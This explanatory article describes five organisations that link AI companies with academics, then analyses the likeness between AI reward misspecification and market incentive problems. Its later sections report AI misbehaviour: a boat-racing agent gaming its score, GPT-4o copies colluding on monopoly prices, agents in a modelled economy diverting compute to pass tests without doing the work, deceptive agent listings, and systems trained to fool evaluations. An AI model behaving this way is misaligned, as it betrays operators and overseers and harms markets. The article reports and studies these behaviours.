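# Organisations that connect AI companies and academic researchers on alignment, economics and institutions

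## What these organisations are and how they began

Five non-profit organisations founded between 2016 and 2023 aim to bring researchers at artificial intelligence companies together with academics in economics, law, political theory and computer science. They are the Partnership on AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the AI Objectives Institute, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Meaning Alignment Institute. They study whether an AI system does what its operator wants, the markets, governments and other arrangements in which people use such systems, and how to make both the systems and the arrangements serve human aims. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of only five to ten full-time researchers work on institutions, economies and cultures as things to align. That estimate includes the AI Objectives Institute and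 several people and groups outside the five.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves or affects want, rather than a flawed substitute. Suppose a town uses an AI system to write its bus timetable. Passengers want to get to work on time without standing in the rain. If the system produces timetables that only look efficient in the operator's monthly report, it is misaligned, even though it hasn't malfunctioned.

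The figure on the monthly report is a proxy, something measurable that people use in place of what they want. Bus operators track the share of buses that leave on time because a computer can count departures but not the relief of catching a connection. Proxies are unavoidable and mostly harmless until somebody starts rewarding people for improving them. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking what people want once it becomes the target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. If drivers are paid for punctual departures, some will pull away while a passenger is still running for the door, which raises the punctuality figure but makes the service worse.

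An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. When a bus company sells a passenger a ride, the family whose bedroom faces the terminus breathes the exhaust. Because of externalities, a system can serve its operator without serving everyone affected. A scheduling system, for example, might follow the company's instructions perfectly and still send every diesel bus past that family's window.

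An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that directs what many people do, such as a market, a court, a firm or a ministry. The authority that licenses the town's buses is one. Its officials change, but a bus company must still apply to it, meet its conditions and answer complaints. It can correct for what the company's proxy leaves out, for instance by charging for fumes, but it can also adopt a bad proxy itself.

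In *The problem with the word alignment*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer (2024) argued that the usual vocabulary of alignment creates bias and confusion, and instead described the institute's purpose as directing the impact of AI towards human autonomy and flourishing. The word "alignment" leaves much unsettled, including whose wants count. A bus timetable system would differ depending on whether it was aligned with the bus company, the passengers or the neighbours.

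### What companies and universities each hold

AI companies have the models, the computing power to train and run them, and the engineers who know how a given system came to behave as it does. Outside researchers can query a released product, but they cannot rerun its training with a different objective to see what changes, and they usually cannot see how millions of people use it. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), which eases these limits, but a university department's budget is far too small to train models at the scale of the leading companies.

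Academic research in several fields is relevant to what AI developers are now trying to do. Economists have studied how to write contracts when nobody can foresee every case. Political theorists and social choice theorists have studied how to combine the wishes of people who disagree, and lawyers know a great deal about how to keep officials from serving their own interests. Academics also have more freedom to publish, since a professor can release an unwelcome finding about a product without clearing it with the firm that sells it.

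The companies' own actions suggest that they see this gap. In *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms*, Microsoft said it was convening outside scholars because the evidence on how AI affects work, education and productivity was still too thin. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Head of Econ Lab* outlines a team with a practical economist, a growth theorist and a specialist in gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will lose influence step by step as AI systems take over economic and political functions.

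None of this shows that anyone needs an intermediary, since companies can hire economists and professors can write papers with people at companies. Clark (2026) described one such paper in *Import AI 459*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. Economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada wrote it to explain why an American "AI economy" that by their measure grows at about 2,000% a year is so hard to see in the GDP statistics.

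An intermediary therefore has to offer something that direct collaboration does not, and two of the five organisations have tried to say what that is. The AI Objectives Institute argued that competition locks developers into one way of building AI, and that an organisation with no plans to scale up models is freer to explore others. It expected mainstream research not to address some of the engineering problems of governable AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation looks for neglected work, asking whether someone would do a project anyway. It observes that academics tend to judge importance by the standards of their own field, and that several groups often race to solve the same problem, in which case one more grant changes little.

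Both organisations argue, in essence, that neither competition over products nor academic credit rewards work on certain questions, and that more meetings between companies and professors would not change those incentives. The argument is reasonable, but both organisations have an obvious interest in making it. It is also very hard to check whether a given piece of work would have been done without them.

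### Boundary organisations and a test

Sociologists of science described intermediary organisations long before AI companies had policy departments. David Guston, an American political scientist, developed the idea of a boundary organisation in work published around 2000. His central case was the office at the US National Institutes of Health that handles patents and licences on government researchers' inventions. Politicians who pay for research want an economic return, and researchers want to keep working by their own standards. The office could satisfy both because a patent counts as a result for a congressional committee and as recognition for a scientist.

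Guston gave three conditions for a boundary organisation. It must provide things that both communities can use for their own purposes, as with the patent. It must involve people from both communities, together with professionals who mediate between them. And it must sit between the two communities and be separately accountable to each. This double accountability keeps the arrangement stable. If the organisation drifts towards one side, the other can withdraw its support, so its survival depends on staying useful to both.

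The concept fits the AI case only loosely. "Academia" is no single master to whom an organisation could report in the way that a federal office reports to Congress, and most of the five have no formal duty to any university. A looser term, bridging organisation, covers a body outside both the AI companies and the university departments that draws people from both into shared work. Three criteria pick out the relevant ones:

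- Independence: the organisation stands outside both sides, so that no AI company or university owns it or can close it by reorganising.
- Mixed participation: people from both sides do some of the work, beyond lending their names.
- Joined subject: the organisation connects alignment to economic or institutional questions.

The requirement of mixed participation comes directly from Guston. The requirement of a joined subject narrows the field, since almost any machine learning conference would qualify without it. Independence replaces Guston's accountability. Because an independent body answers to neither side, it is harder for either to influence, but both can ignore it more easily.

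### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, known as the Partnership on AI, on 28 September 2016. The founders wanted a place to work out recommended practices for the industry. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind served as interim co-chairs, and Terah Lyons was the first executive director. Membership soon spread beyond the founding companies, and in 2024 the organisation had 126 partners from industry, academia and civil society in 16 countries. Rebecca Finlay is now chief executive, according to the Partnership on AI.

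Partnership on AI's programmes now include AI safety, public policy, and labour and the economy. Its *Organization* listing shows four non-profit partners added in April 2026, including the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the economic gains from AI.

The Partnership was designed for mixed participation. It is weakest on independence, because large technology companies created it and several of them have employees on its board. It covers both safety and labour, but its separate programmes make the connection between them less clear, so it only narrowly meets the joined-subject criterion. Yet its formal ties to the communities it stands between also make it the closest of the five to what Guston had in mind.

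### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation grew out of the paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on how AI systems might help people, machines and organisations cooperate. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, and colleagues mostly at DeepMind published it in December 2020. The first workshop on the subject took place the same month at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The foundation followed in 2021 as a charity, with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million.

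The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to fund and encourage work that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. It defines this as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and concedes that the definition needs more work. It also concedes a more serious problem, which is that the same skills can be used to cause harm. A system that understands other agents well enough to cooperate with them better can also deceive them better, and one that can bind itself to an agreement can also bind itself to carrying out a threat. The foundation therefore favours differential progress, meaning research that advances the helpful abilities faster than those that serve manipulation or coercion. Its mission depends on separating the two in advance, and how well anyone can do that is an open question.

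The foundation had no chief executive for about five years. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would take the post in October 2026, after two years working on strategy at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on law and AI, chairs the trustees, and Lewis Hammond is research director.

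The foundation is a separate charity with its own endowment, so it counts as independent, although some trustees work for Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Company and academic researchers have both taken part since the agenda, and some people belong to both groups. Thore Graepel, a trustee, has held posts at Google DeepMind and University College London at the same time, and Natasha Jaques, an adviser, has combined posts at Google DeepMind and the University of Washington. The foundation focuses more on institutions, since it treats AI systems as part of networks of people and organisations. It covers economics mainly by studying bargaining and strategic behaviour.

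### The AI Objectives Institute

The AI Objectives Institute grew largely out of the career of Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist who co-founded it in 2021. He had a doctorate in computer science and law, and worked from 2006 to 2018 at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. There he helped create Let's Encrypt, a free service that lets websites encrypt their traffic. According to *Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)*, a memorial post, he turned to the risks of AI around 2017. He was the Partnership on AI's first director of research from 2018 to 2020.

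In *About Peter Eckersley*, Eckersley called the institute a non-profit for work on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". The founders saw AI systems and markets as alike because both pursue objectives that may leave out things people care about. This comparison attracted people who already worried about corporations that maximise profit whatever the consequences, but it also drew suspicion. When a critic online accused the institute of having a political agenda, Eckersley replied that the group was trying hard to avoid one and wanted input from people with other political views.

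Eckersley died in San Francisco on 2 September 2022, aged 44, of complications from cancer treatment. In March 2023, the association of privacy professionals reported that Deger Turan, an AI entrepreneur, had signed on to lead Eckersley's institute (IAPP, 2023). The Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* profile calls Turan the first president and chief executive of Eckersley's institute. Eckersley had described himself as co-founder and chief scientist, so he seems never to have held that title.

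Under Turan the institute built Talk to the City, software that uses a language model to sort open-ended survey answers into distinct viewpoints. Turan moved to Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan* page. Colleen McKenzie has served as executive director. It is less clear who leads the institute in 2026, because *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)*, a page from the AI safety research training programme MATS, lists Turan as president but also describes the post as one he held before Metaculus.

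Cause IQ, which compiles American charity records, gives 2021 as the year the AI Objectives Institute was formed, while Holdings' *Ai Objectives Institute* profile dates the ruling on its tax-exempt status to September 2024. The wording of its mission has changed from "transformations of capitalism". A donation page, *Ai Objectives Institute*, now describes work on AI, markets and bureaucracies, and includes "free markets" among the means of keeping human objectives at the core of economic systems. Both versions reflect an interest in what large systems pursue. In March 2026 the institute was recruiting economists, engineers and writers.

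Of the five organisations, the AI Objectives Institute most directly meets the joined-subject criterion, and no company or university owns it. The evidence on participation is weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *AI Objectives Institute* (2023), the organisation brought together volunteer researchers from leading AI labs, product builders, and experts in psychology, political theory and economics. However, a funder is likely to describe its grantee favourably, and the notice does not give the number of volunteers or how much work they did.

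### The Collective Intelligence Project and the Meaning Alignment Institute

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project around the start of 2023. Siddarth had worked at Microsoft as a political economist, and Huang had been an engineer at DeepMind. They started from the idea that societies facing a powerful technology seem to have to give up either progress, safety or public participation. They thought better ways of making collective decisions could allow societies to keep all three, and they set up the project to design and test such methods. Siddarth became its executive director. By 2025 Huang was working on the social impacts of AI at Anthropic, according to The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?*

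The project is formally independent and works only on governance. Its founders came from companies, and one of them has since returned to a company. Organisations that connect companies and researchers are meant to enable such moves, but these moves could also pull the project's agenda towards the interests of those employers.

Joe Edelman, Ellie Hain and Oliver Klingefjord founded the Meaning Alignment Institute in 2023. Edelman had earlier helped to start the "time well spent" campaign against apps designed to capture attention. The founders had a similar concern about AI. They thought that clicks and ratings are poor proxies for what people find meaningful, so a system trained on them will serve people badly. They wanted to collect a fuller account of people's values and train models on that. In 2025 the institute and a group of academic co-authors extended this aim to institutions under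 the name Full-Stack Alignment. Shallow Review places Full-Stack Alignment in the same small category as the AI Objectives Institute. The extension matters for the joined-subject criterion because the early work was mostly about individuals and models. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, has worked with the founders alongside the academics.

The five organisations have some people in common. Horvitz helped to start the Partnership on AI and later became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Eckersley left the Partnership for his own institute. When two of these organisations agree, they may be drawing on the same few people.

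| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Stated goal | Main activity | Position in 2026, unless dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | US non-profit | AI that benefits people and society | Recommended practices, working groups | Active; Rebecca Finlay chief executive |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | Charity | Cooperative intelligence of advanced AI, for the benefit of all | Grants, fellowships, workshops | Active; first chief executive starts in October |
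| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | US non-profit, tax-exempt since 2024 | AI and economic systems with human objectives at their core | Research and software, including Talk to the City | Hiring in March; leadership unclear |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 2022–23 | Non-profit | Progress, safety and participation together | Methods for public input into AI | Led by Siddarth; Huang at Anthropic (2025) |
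| Meaning Alignment Institute | 2023 | Non-profit | AI and institutions that serve what people find meaningful | Research on representing values | Full-Stack Alignment programme (2025) |

### Cases at the edge

A university centre with company sponsors can closely resemble a bridging organisation but lack independence. UT Austin's *Cross-Cutting Themes* page describes a research programme with the right mix of subjects. One strand covers reward functions for AI systems and the harmful traits of AI companions, and another covers how automating creative work shifts power within society and its institutions. If a company paid for part of such a programme and sent engineers to work in it, the programme would have mixed participation and arguably a joined subject. It would not be independent, because the university would still employ the staff and could still shut the programme down.

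Independence in this sense describes an organisation's institutional position and does not guarantee that it will speak freely. A tenured professor in a sponsored centre may well be freer to criticise an AI company than an employee of the Partnership on AI is.

A company's own policy team more clearly fails to qualify. OpenAI's Strategic Futures unit covers catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, effects on the labour market, and relations between AI companies, governments and society, and it joins these subjects better than several of the five do. But Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who joined in July 2026 to help lead it, reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026). The unit's members work with the company's own technical and legal staff. A company can also dissolve a team it has set up. OpenAI formed a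 Mission Alignment team in 2024 and had reportedly dissolved it by February 2026, giving its leader a new title, according to Panda's *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (2026), which relayed the news from the newsletter Platformer.

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute comes closer to mixed participation because its purpose is to bring outside scholars together. It is still part of Microsoft, and it focuses on work and education, with little sign of alignment research.

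The Econ Lab that the OpenAI Foundation advertised is harder to classify. The foundation is a non-profit, and the advertisement allows for grants, fellowships and research commissioned from outsiders, much like the work the Cooperative AI Foundation funds. But the OpenAI Foundation also controls the OpenAI company, so the lab would not be independent of the company, however freely its grantees published. For a researcher, working on one of its grants might still differ very little from working on a grant from an independent funder.

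## The theory that AI systems and markets pose the same incentive problem

The founders of the AI Objectives Institute compared AI systems with markets because they thought both go wrong for the same reason. Their argument has four steps:

1. The people who design an AI system can specify only a proxy for what they want.
2. The harder a system optimises a proxy, the further the outcome can move from what its designers wanted.
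3. Firms and bureaucracies optimise proxies too.
4. Remedies for misbehaving firms and bureaucracies may therefore work on AI systems, and lessons from AI may help to repair institutions.

Bridging organisations have a stake in whether the theory is true. If it is, an economist who studies tax evasion can teach something to an engineer who trains AI systems, and it is worth introducing them. The two could learn little from each other if the likeness is superficial.

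### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training AI systems. Designers write a reward function, which scores every action the system could take in every situation, and training steers the system towards whatever scores well. OpenAI trained a system this way on a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

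*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that reward functions, like contracts, will always have gaps of this kind, although better engineering might have fixed the boat's. At the time, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a computer scientist at Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield was a professor of law and economics at the University of Southern California. She now chairs the Cooperative AI Foundation's trustees.

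To control a worker perfectly, an employer would need what economists call a complete contingent contract. It would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible state of the world, and a court or someone else would have to be able to enforce it. Nobody can write such a contract. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract, and most of the causes they have found for the gaps have counterparts in the design of AI systems.

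| Why a contract has gaps | Why a reward function has gaps |
|---|---|
| The parties did not think of every case | The designers did not think of every case |
| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | Engineering more terms costs too much |
| No court could verify the fact that matters | No known technique can teach the system the term that matters |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward when they know more |
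| The parties leave disputes for a judge to settle | The designers leave the gap for a third party to fill |
| One party keeps quiet to protect an advantage | The designers hide information to improve training, or an advanced system hides it to protect its reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that strategic behaviour, in the last row, carries over less well than the other rows, because people don't negotiate with a machine over its reward function. They concluded that flawed rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that AI researchers should therefore look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

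In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when an employer can measure only some of a job's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test results will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Designers of self-driving cars face the same difficulty. They can easily reward a quick journey but can hardly reward courtesy to other drivers, so the car may drive better if they reward speed less than they could.

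Contract theorists also consider selling the firm to the agent, which means giving the decision-maker all of the resulting profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested an equivalent for an AI system that tags photographs on a social network. Designers could reward it for its tags and also for the network's size, advertising revenue and freedom from bad publicity, all of which an offensive label would hurt. This seems less promising than the advice about measurement, because revenue and publicity are proxies too, and a system that optimised for them could do harm that one built only to tag photographs would not.

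However, they mainly emphasise what fills the gaps in contracts between people. They borrowed an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward function covers only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid by the box will walk around the vase, even if the contract doesn't mention vases.

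She does this because her contract also contains implied terms. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, future employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel guilty. Both sides know this when they make the agreement, so they don't have to list every object in the building.

Unlike the worker, the robot cannot predict which actions other people would condemn, and such a prediction would not affect its choices. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on giving AI systems both abilities, including a counterpart to guilt, in which the system assigns a loss to any action it expects people to judge wrong. They did not want designers to give the system a fixed list of values, because the right action depends on the case. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, people would not mind a broken vase, unless the patients consider the vase sacred and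 believe breaking it will anger the gods.

Prediction has improved a great deal since 2018. A current language model, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, will usually answer that the robot should avoid the vase. It is harder to make a model act on that knowledge. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write code with security flaws. After the training, the model also suggested that a user who had trouble with a spouse hire an assassin, which it had not done before. It could presumably still have predicted that most people think murder is wrong.

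### Direct and social alignment

A reward function can leave out something the operator wants, or something that matters only to other people. On this basis, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom*. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

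In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises engagement on a social network, and the system also makes users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the problem is one of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the same software poses a problem of social alignment, because it is doing what he wants at other people's expense.

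Direct alignment can fail because the operator has not worked out what she wants, because she does not convey it, or because the system does not carry it out. If a man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to call Jon and it rings his boss instead of his brother Jonathan, his command has not conveyed his goal. Implementation fails when a developer removes race from the data for a hiring system, but the system infers it from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. Engineers can work on all of these problems.

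They have less to offer on social alignment, because people disagree about what they want. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, under mild-looking conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society is to let one person decide. Adding up everyone's welfare also has problems, for which Korinek and Balwit cite a 2019 paper that Eckersley wrote before he co-founded his institute.

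The theory requires only a partial ranking of options. Members of a society may agree that option A is better than B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A system counts as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings that members agree on. This standard is weaker for larger groups because they agree on less. It also permits some externalities. When a company's AI system takes customers from a rival, the rival suffers, but most societies accept that kind of harm as part of competition.

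This standard is coherent but undemanding. Most people would agree that an AI system should not discriminate against a minority, but they agree much less about how many jobs a society should give up for cheaper goods. Korinek and Balwit leave such questions to governance, which means leaving them to institutions that may be pursuing proxies of their own.

Where people agree that something is harmful, the authorities can ban it, or tax it if it also does some good. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, in addition to those that bind their operators. A regulator can check one lending algorithm for bias more easily than the decisions of many loan officers.

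### A worked example with a tax and a penalty

A simple calculation shows how far the likeness between a firm and an AI system goes. Suppose a factory makes q units of a good each day and earns a profit of 20q − q². The squared term means that each extra unit earns less than the one before. Smoke from the factory does damage of 8q to people nearby. The net value to everyone is the profit minus the damage:

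20q − q² − 8q = 12q − q²

An owner who cares only about profit will expand output until one more unit would add no profit, which happens at q = 10. Profit is then 100 and damage is 80, so the net value is 20. The best output for everyone combined is q = 6, where profit is 84 and damage is 48, so the net value is 36.

As the factory grows from nothing to six units, profit and net value rise together, so profit seems a decent guide to the public good. From six units to ten, profit rises by 16 but net value falls by 16. A less capable owner who could produce only six units would therefore do more good than one who produced ten. Stronger optimisation can in this way widen the gap between a proxy, here profit, and the aim, here net value.

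Strong optimisation does not always do much harm. If the smoke caused damage of only 1 per unit, the owner would still choose ten units and the net value would be 90, almost the same as the best possible 90.25. The claim about strong optimisation therefore needs conditions. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out some conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy makes people worse off. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) builds on their result.

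The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the damage. If the owner must pay 8 for each unit, his own costs include the damage and he chooses q = 6. The tax payment does not change the net value, since the government gains what the owner loses.

| Case | Output | Profit before tax | Damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Tax of 8 per unit | 6 | 84 | 48 | 36 |
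| Tax of 8, with half the output hidden | 8 | 96 | 64 | 32, minus the cost of hiding |
| Tax of 20 per unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tax's weakness is that the government must measure output. If the owner hides half of it, he pays an average of 4 per unit and chooses q = 8. The net value is 32, which still looks good. But hiding half the output leaves him with 64 after tax, while honest reporting would leave him with 36, so he would be willing to spend up to 28 on false accounts and secret warehouses. If he spends more than 12, the net value falls below the 20 it would be with no tax, even though the rate is exactly right.

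The tax can also be set at the wrong rate. At 20 per unit, the factory closes and the net value is zero. In this example, any tax above 16 per unit, which is twice the true damage, does worse than no tax.

Suppose a town's AI system chooses q, the number of late-night buses. The designer wants to maximise the benefit to passengers minus the noise for residents, 12q − q², but her reward function includes only the benefit to passengers, 20q − q², so the system schedules ten buses. If she adds a penalty of 8 per bus, it schedules six, or eight if the noise sensors miss half of the buses. If she is overcautious and sets the penalty at 20, it schedules none. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar risk in a real proposal to penalise a robot for any effect it has on its surroundings. The robot's job is to move boxes, so its owner wants some of those effects.

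The sums are identical, but the designer and the factory owner want different things. The bus system's designer overlooked the noise and will gladly add it to the reward once she notices it, whereas the factory owner knows about the smoke and would pay to keep it out of his accounts. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the designer has a direct alignment problem and the owner creates a social alignment problem. A bus company that knew about the noise and did not care would be in the owner's position, and better engineering would not help the residents.

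### Whether a market has an objective

Eckersley thought that a whole market in effect aims at something. This is less obvious than it is for a factory, whose owner aims at profit, or a ministry, which may have targets for waiting times or arrests. In a forum thread about the AI Objectives Institute, he wrote that some bad outcomes of markets occur because the function that markets systematically optimise is missing components. The Full-Stack Alignment programme and much of the concern about gradual disempowerment rely on a similar view of institutions.

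*A market is a neural network*, an online essay, develops the same idea. A neural network learns by sending corrections back through its layers, from output to input. In a market, consumers' demand for finished goods changes what firms buy from their suppliers, and money carries the signal back along the supply chain. The essay acknowledges that the analogy is sketchy, as it leaves out externalities and the question of whether satisfying consumers is like maximising any well-defined function. Leaving out externalities matters here, because they are the main reason to think that a market has a term missing.

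Another commenter in the thread objected that a market has no source code that someone could edit to change its objective. The commenter saw a market as people trading voluntarily, each for their own reasons. On this view, bad outcomes come from how those people's choices interact, not from a designer who gave the market the wrong goal.

Economic theory partly supports each side. With perfect competition and a market for everything people care about, trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, this outcome maximises a measure of social welfare that weights people according to what they owned at the start. In that sense an ideal market has an objective, though nobody chose it and it gives little weight to the poor. But real markets do not meet these conditions, so the result gives no reason to think that they maximise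 anything.

The commenter was therefore right about markets as a whole. The comparison with AI is close for a firm or ministry that works to a target, but much looser for a market. The tax example still works, because a government can change what each firm pays without first finding the market's objective. But it has to predict how all the firms will respond to one another, which is much harder than predicting what one factory will do.

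Somebody must also decide which terms are missing, and much of the thread was about who that would be. The critic who accused the institute of having a political agenda was Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who had discussed the institute in a post about a round of grants. He thought the institute wanted to bring AI under democratic control and then use AI to force that agenda on people. He opposed the agenda, but also thought nobody should use AI to force any agenda on people.

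Eckersley answered that the institute's first public statements had overemphasised the failures of markets. He wrote that the aim was to ask systematically whether and how to add missing incentives to markets, never to dismantle them. He also thought the institute had said too little about the failures of government. Taxes, subsidies, regulations and product labels can all backfire through Goodhart's law, and he saw these failures as deeply analogous to failures of AI safety. He thought the left and the right disagree partly because they start with different beliefs about how often markets and bureaucracies go wrong. The institute wanted to reduce both market and government failures.

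Mowshowitz replied that if the institute had no political agenda, its communications were highly misleading, and that he had other disagreements with it. A third participant suggested that when people hear that capitalism could be improved, they tend to suspect a hidden plan to replace it, and pointed out that the book *Inadequate Equilibria* had made a similar criticism of markets in the language of academic economics without alarming anyone.

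Eckersley had a good answer to the charge that the institute was simply against markets. In the factory example, he was concerned about both the missing tax of 8 and the ruinous tax of 20. But his answer does not remove politics from the project, because somebody must decide that the smoke does damage of 8 and not 2 or 15, and people who live near the factory will disagree with people who work in it. Eckersley conceded part of this point, writing that the institute tried not to take strong positions on which goals society should pursue, but might take positions on how society should choose its economic goals.

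### The black-box objection

Another objection came from a commenter on issue 160 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, who accepted that markets and AI systems have similar problems but doubted that the remedies transfer. The commenter argued that economic policy must treat people as black boxes because nobody can see exactly how they make decisions. AI designers, by contrast, may learn to inspect a system's weights closely enough to know what algorithm it runs. They can also copy a system and put the copies in identical situations, which is impossible with people, who remember what happened last time. Using only methods that work on an economy would mean giving up most of these advantages. The commenter thought it more plausible that AI alignment could help to improve capitalism.

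Korinek and Balwit partly answer this in a footnote, where they say that giving incentives to a person differs only in degree from building an AI system from scratch. An employer offers incentives because she has limited ability to change what her workers want. But parents, managers and religions do change people's goals, and programmers often have to work around old software they cannot alter.

The objection is also weaker in practice than in principle. Hadfield and Koh describe the most advanced AI systems as inscrutable for two reasons. Nobody, including the people who build them, fully understands how such large neural networks work. Companies also train these systems in secret, so outsiders do not know what went into them. To a regulator or a professor, an AI system is therefore about as opaque as the firm that makes it.

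In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, the economists Chen, Hansen and Lu propose treating AI systems as black boxes and testing them as laboratories test human subjects, by having them play games with known payoffs and inferring their preferences from their choices. They had tried this with Amit Dhanda in 2025 on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model played fifty sessions of games about trust, bargaining and cooperation. Its measured guilt, meaning its dislike of coming out ahead of the other player, was 0.67, against 0.24 for people. Its envy was close to the human level. People in earlier experiments gave some weight to doing what they would want everyone to do, but the model gave this almost none. Chen and colleagues, who call such assistants "nice but naïve", also found that the model's choices barely changed when the payoffs did.

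The researchers then used a few hundred artificial examples to retrain one copy of the model to be purely selfish and another to give weight to the action it would want everyone to take. Economists cannot alter human subjects in this way. In a simulated market where pairs of copies set prices, the original model drifted up to the monopoly price and sometimes above it when it was instructed not to undermine profits. The selfish version settled at the monopoly price, while the moral version resisted stable collusion. The moral version's score for resisting attempts to get around its safety rules also rose from 0.22 to 0.84, although it made false statements as often as before.

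These results come from the researchers proposing the method, and GPT-4o is several generations old, but the results still answer part of the objection. Economists did not need to see inside the model to find out that it would collude. Their method was more powerful because they could copy and retrain the model, an ability the commenter thought economic methods would waste. The black-box objection still counts against an organisation that relies on economic remedies alone.

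A company could train its system to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the payoffs and descriptions so that a system cannot rely on memory, and treating any attempt to fool the test as the law treats devices that cheat on car emissions tests. Hadfield and Koh expect similar trouble with disclosure. Banks tend to game regulators' stress tests, and AI companies may have a lot of room to manipulate what they reveal, like the factory owner who hides half his output.

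### How the argument fares in an economy of AI agents

The claim that designers can specify only a proxy has held up best of the four steps. Hadfield and Koh apply it to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They write that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Someone could now tell an agent to make $1 million on a retail website, for example, an instruction that leaves almost everything unspecified.

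The claim about strong optimisation needs more qualification than it usually gets. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, built a model of an economy in which every firm gives its computing capacity, A, to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for useful work and diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the software. It chooses b to maximise

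m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the useful work, f(b) is a proxy score that the owner does not value, and m is the share of profit that people can expect to keep given the risk of a disaster that hits all firms. The owner knows what the agent is maximising but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity, so the contract is incomplete.

Prices limit how much capacity the agents divert. When the agents divert a lot, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful work more profitable, which draws capacity back to it. But Pinter also assumes that diversion makes the disaster more likely, and his example of AI agents harming other firms is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A disaster cuts profits but does not affect the proxy score,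 so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive and increases diversion. The model can then settle in a good state with little diversion or a bad one with a lot.

This theoretical result depends on the assumed form of the proxy score and of the risk. To put numbers on the result, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers pointed to the good state. He calls the exercise exploratory, and AI models are a questionable source for estimates of AI misbehaviour. His model does establish that a fixed proxy and a capable optimiser are not enough to predict a disaster, because the outcome also depends on the prices around the optimiser.

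The claim that institutions optimise proxies holds for firms with targets, but the new work suggests that it leaves much of what goes wrong in markets unexplained. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulation of markets full of AI agents, separates an agent's general reasoning ability from what it calls economic alignment, which means keeping markets stable and protecting human welfare. A highly capable agent can make a market collapse by setting prices that are rational only from its own standpoint. In another scenario, one operator runs agents under many false identities to flood a market with deceptive listings, and those agents may be perfectly aligned with their operator.

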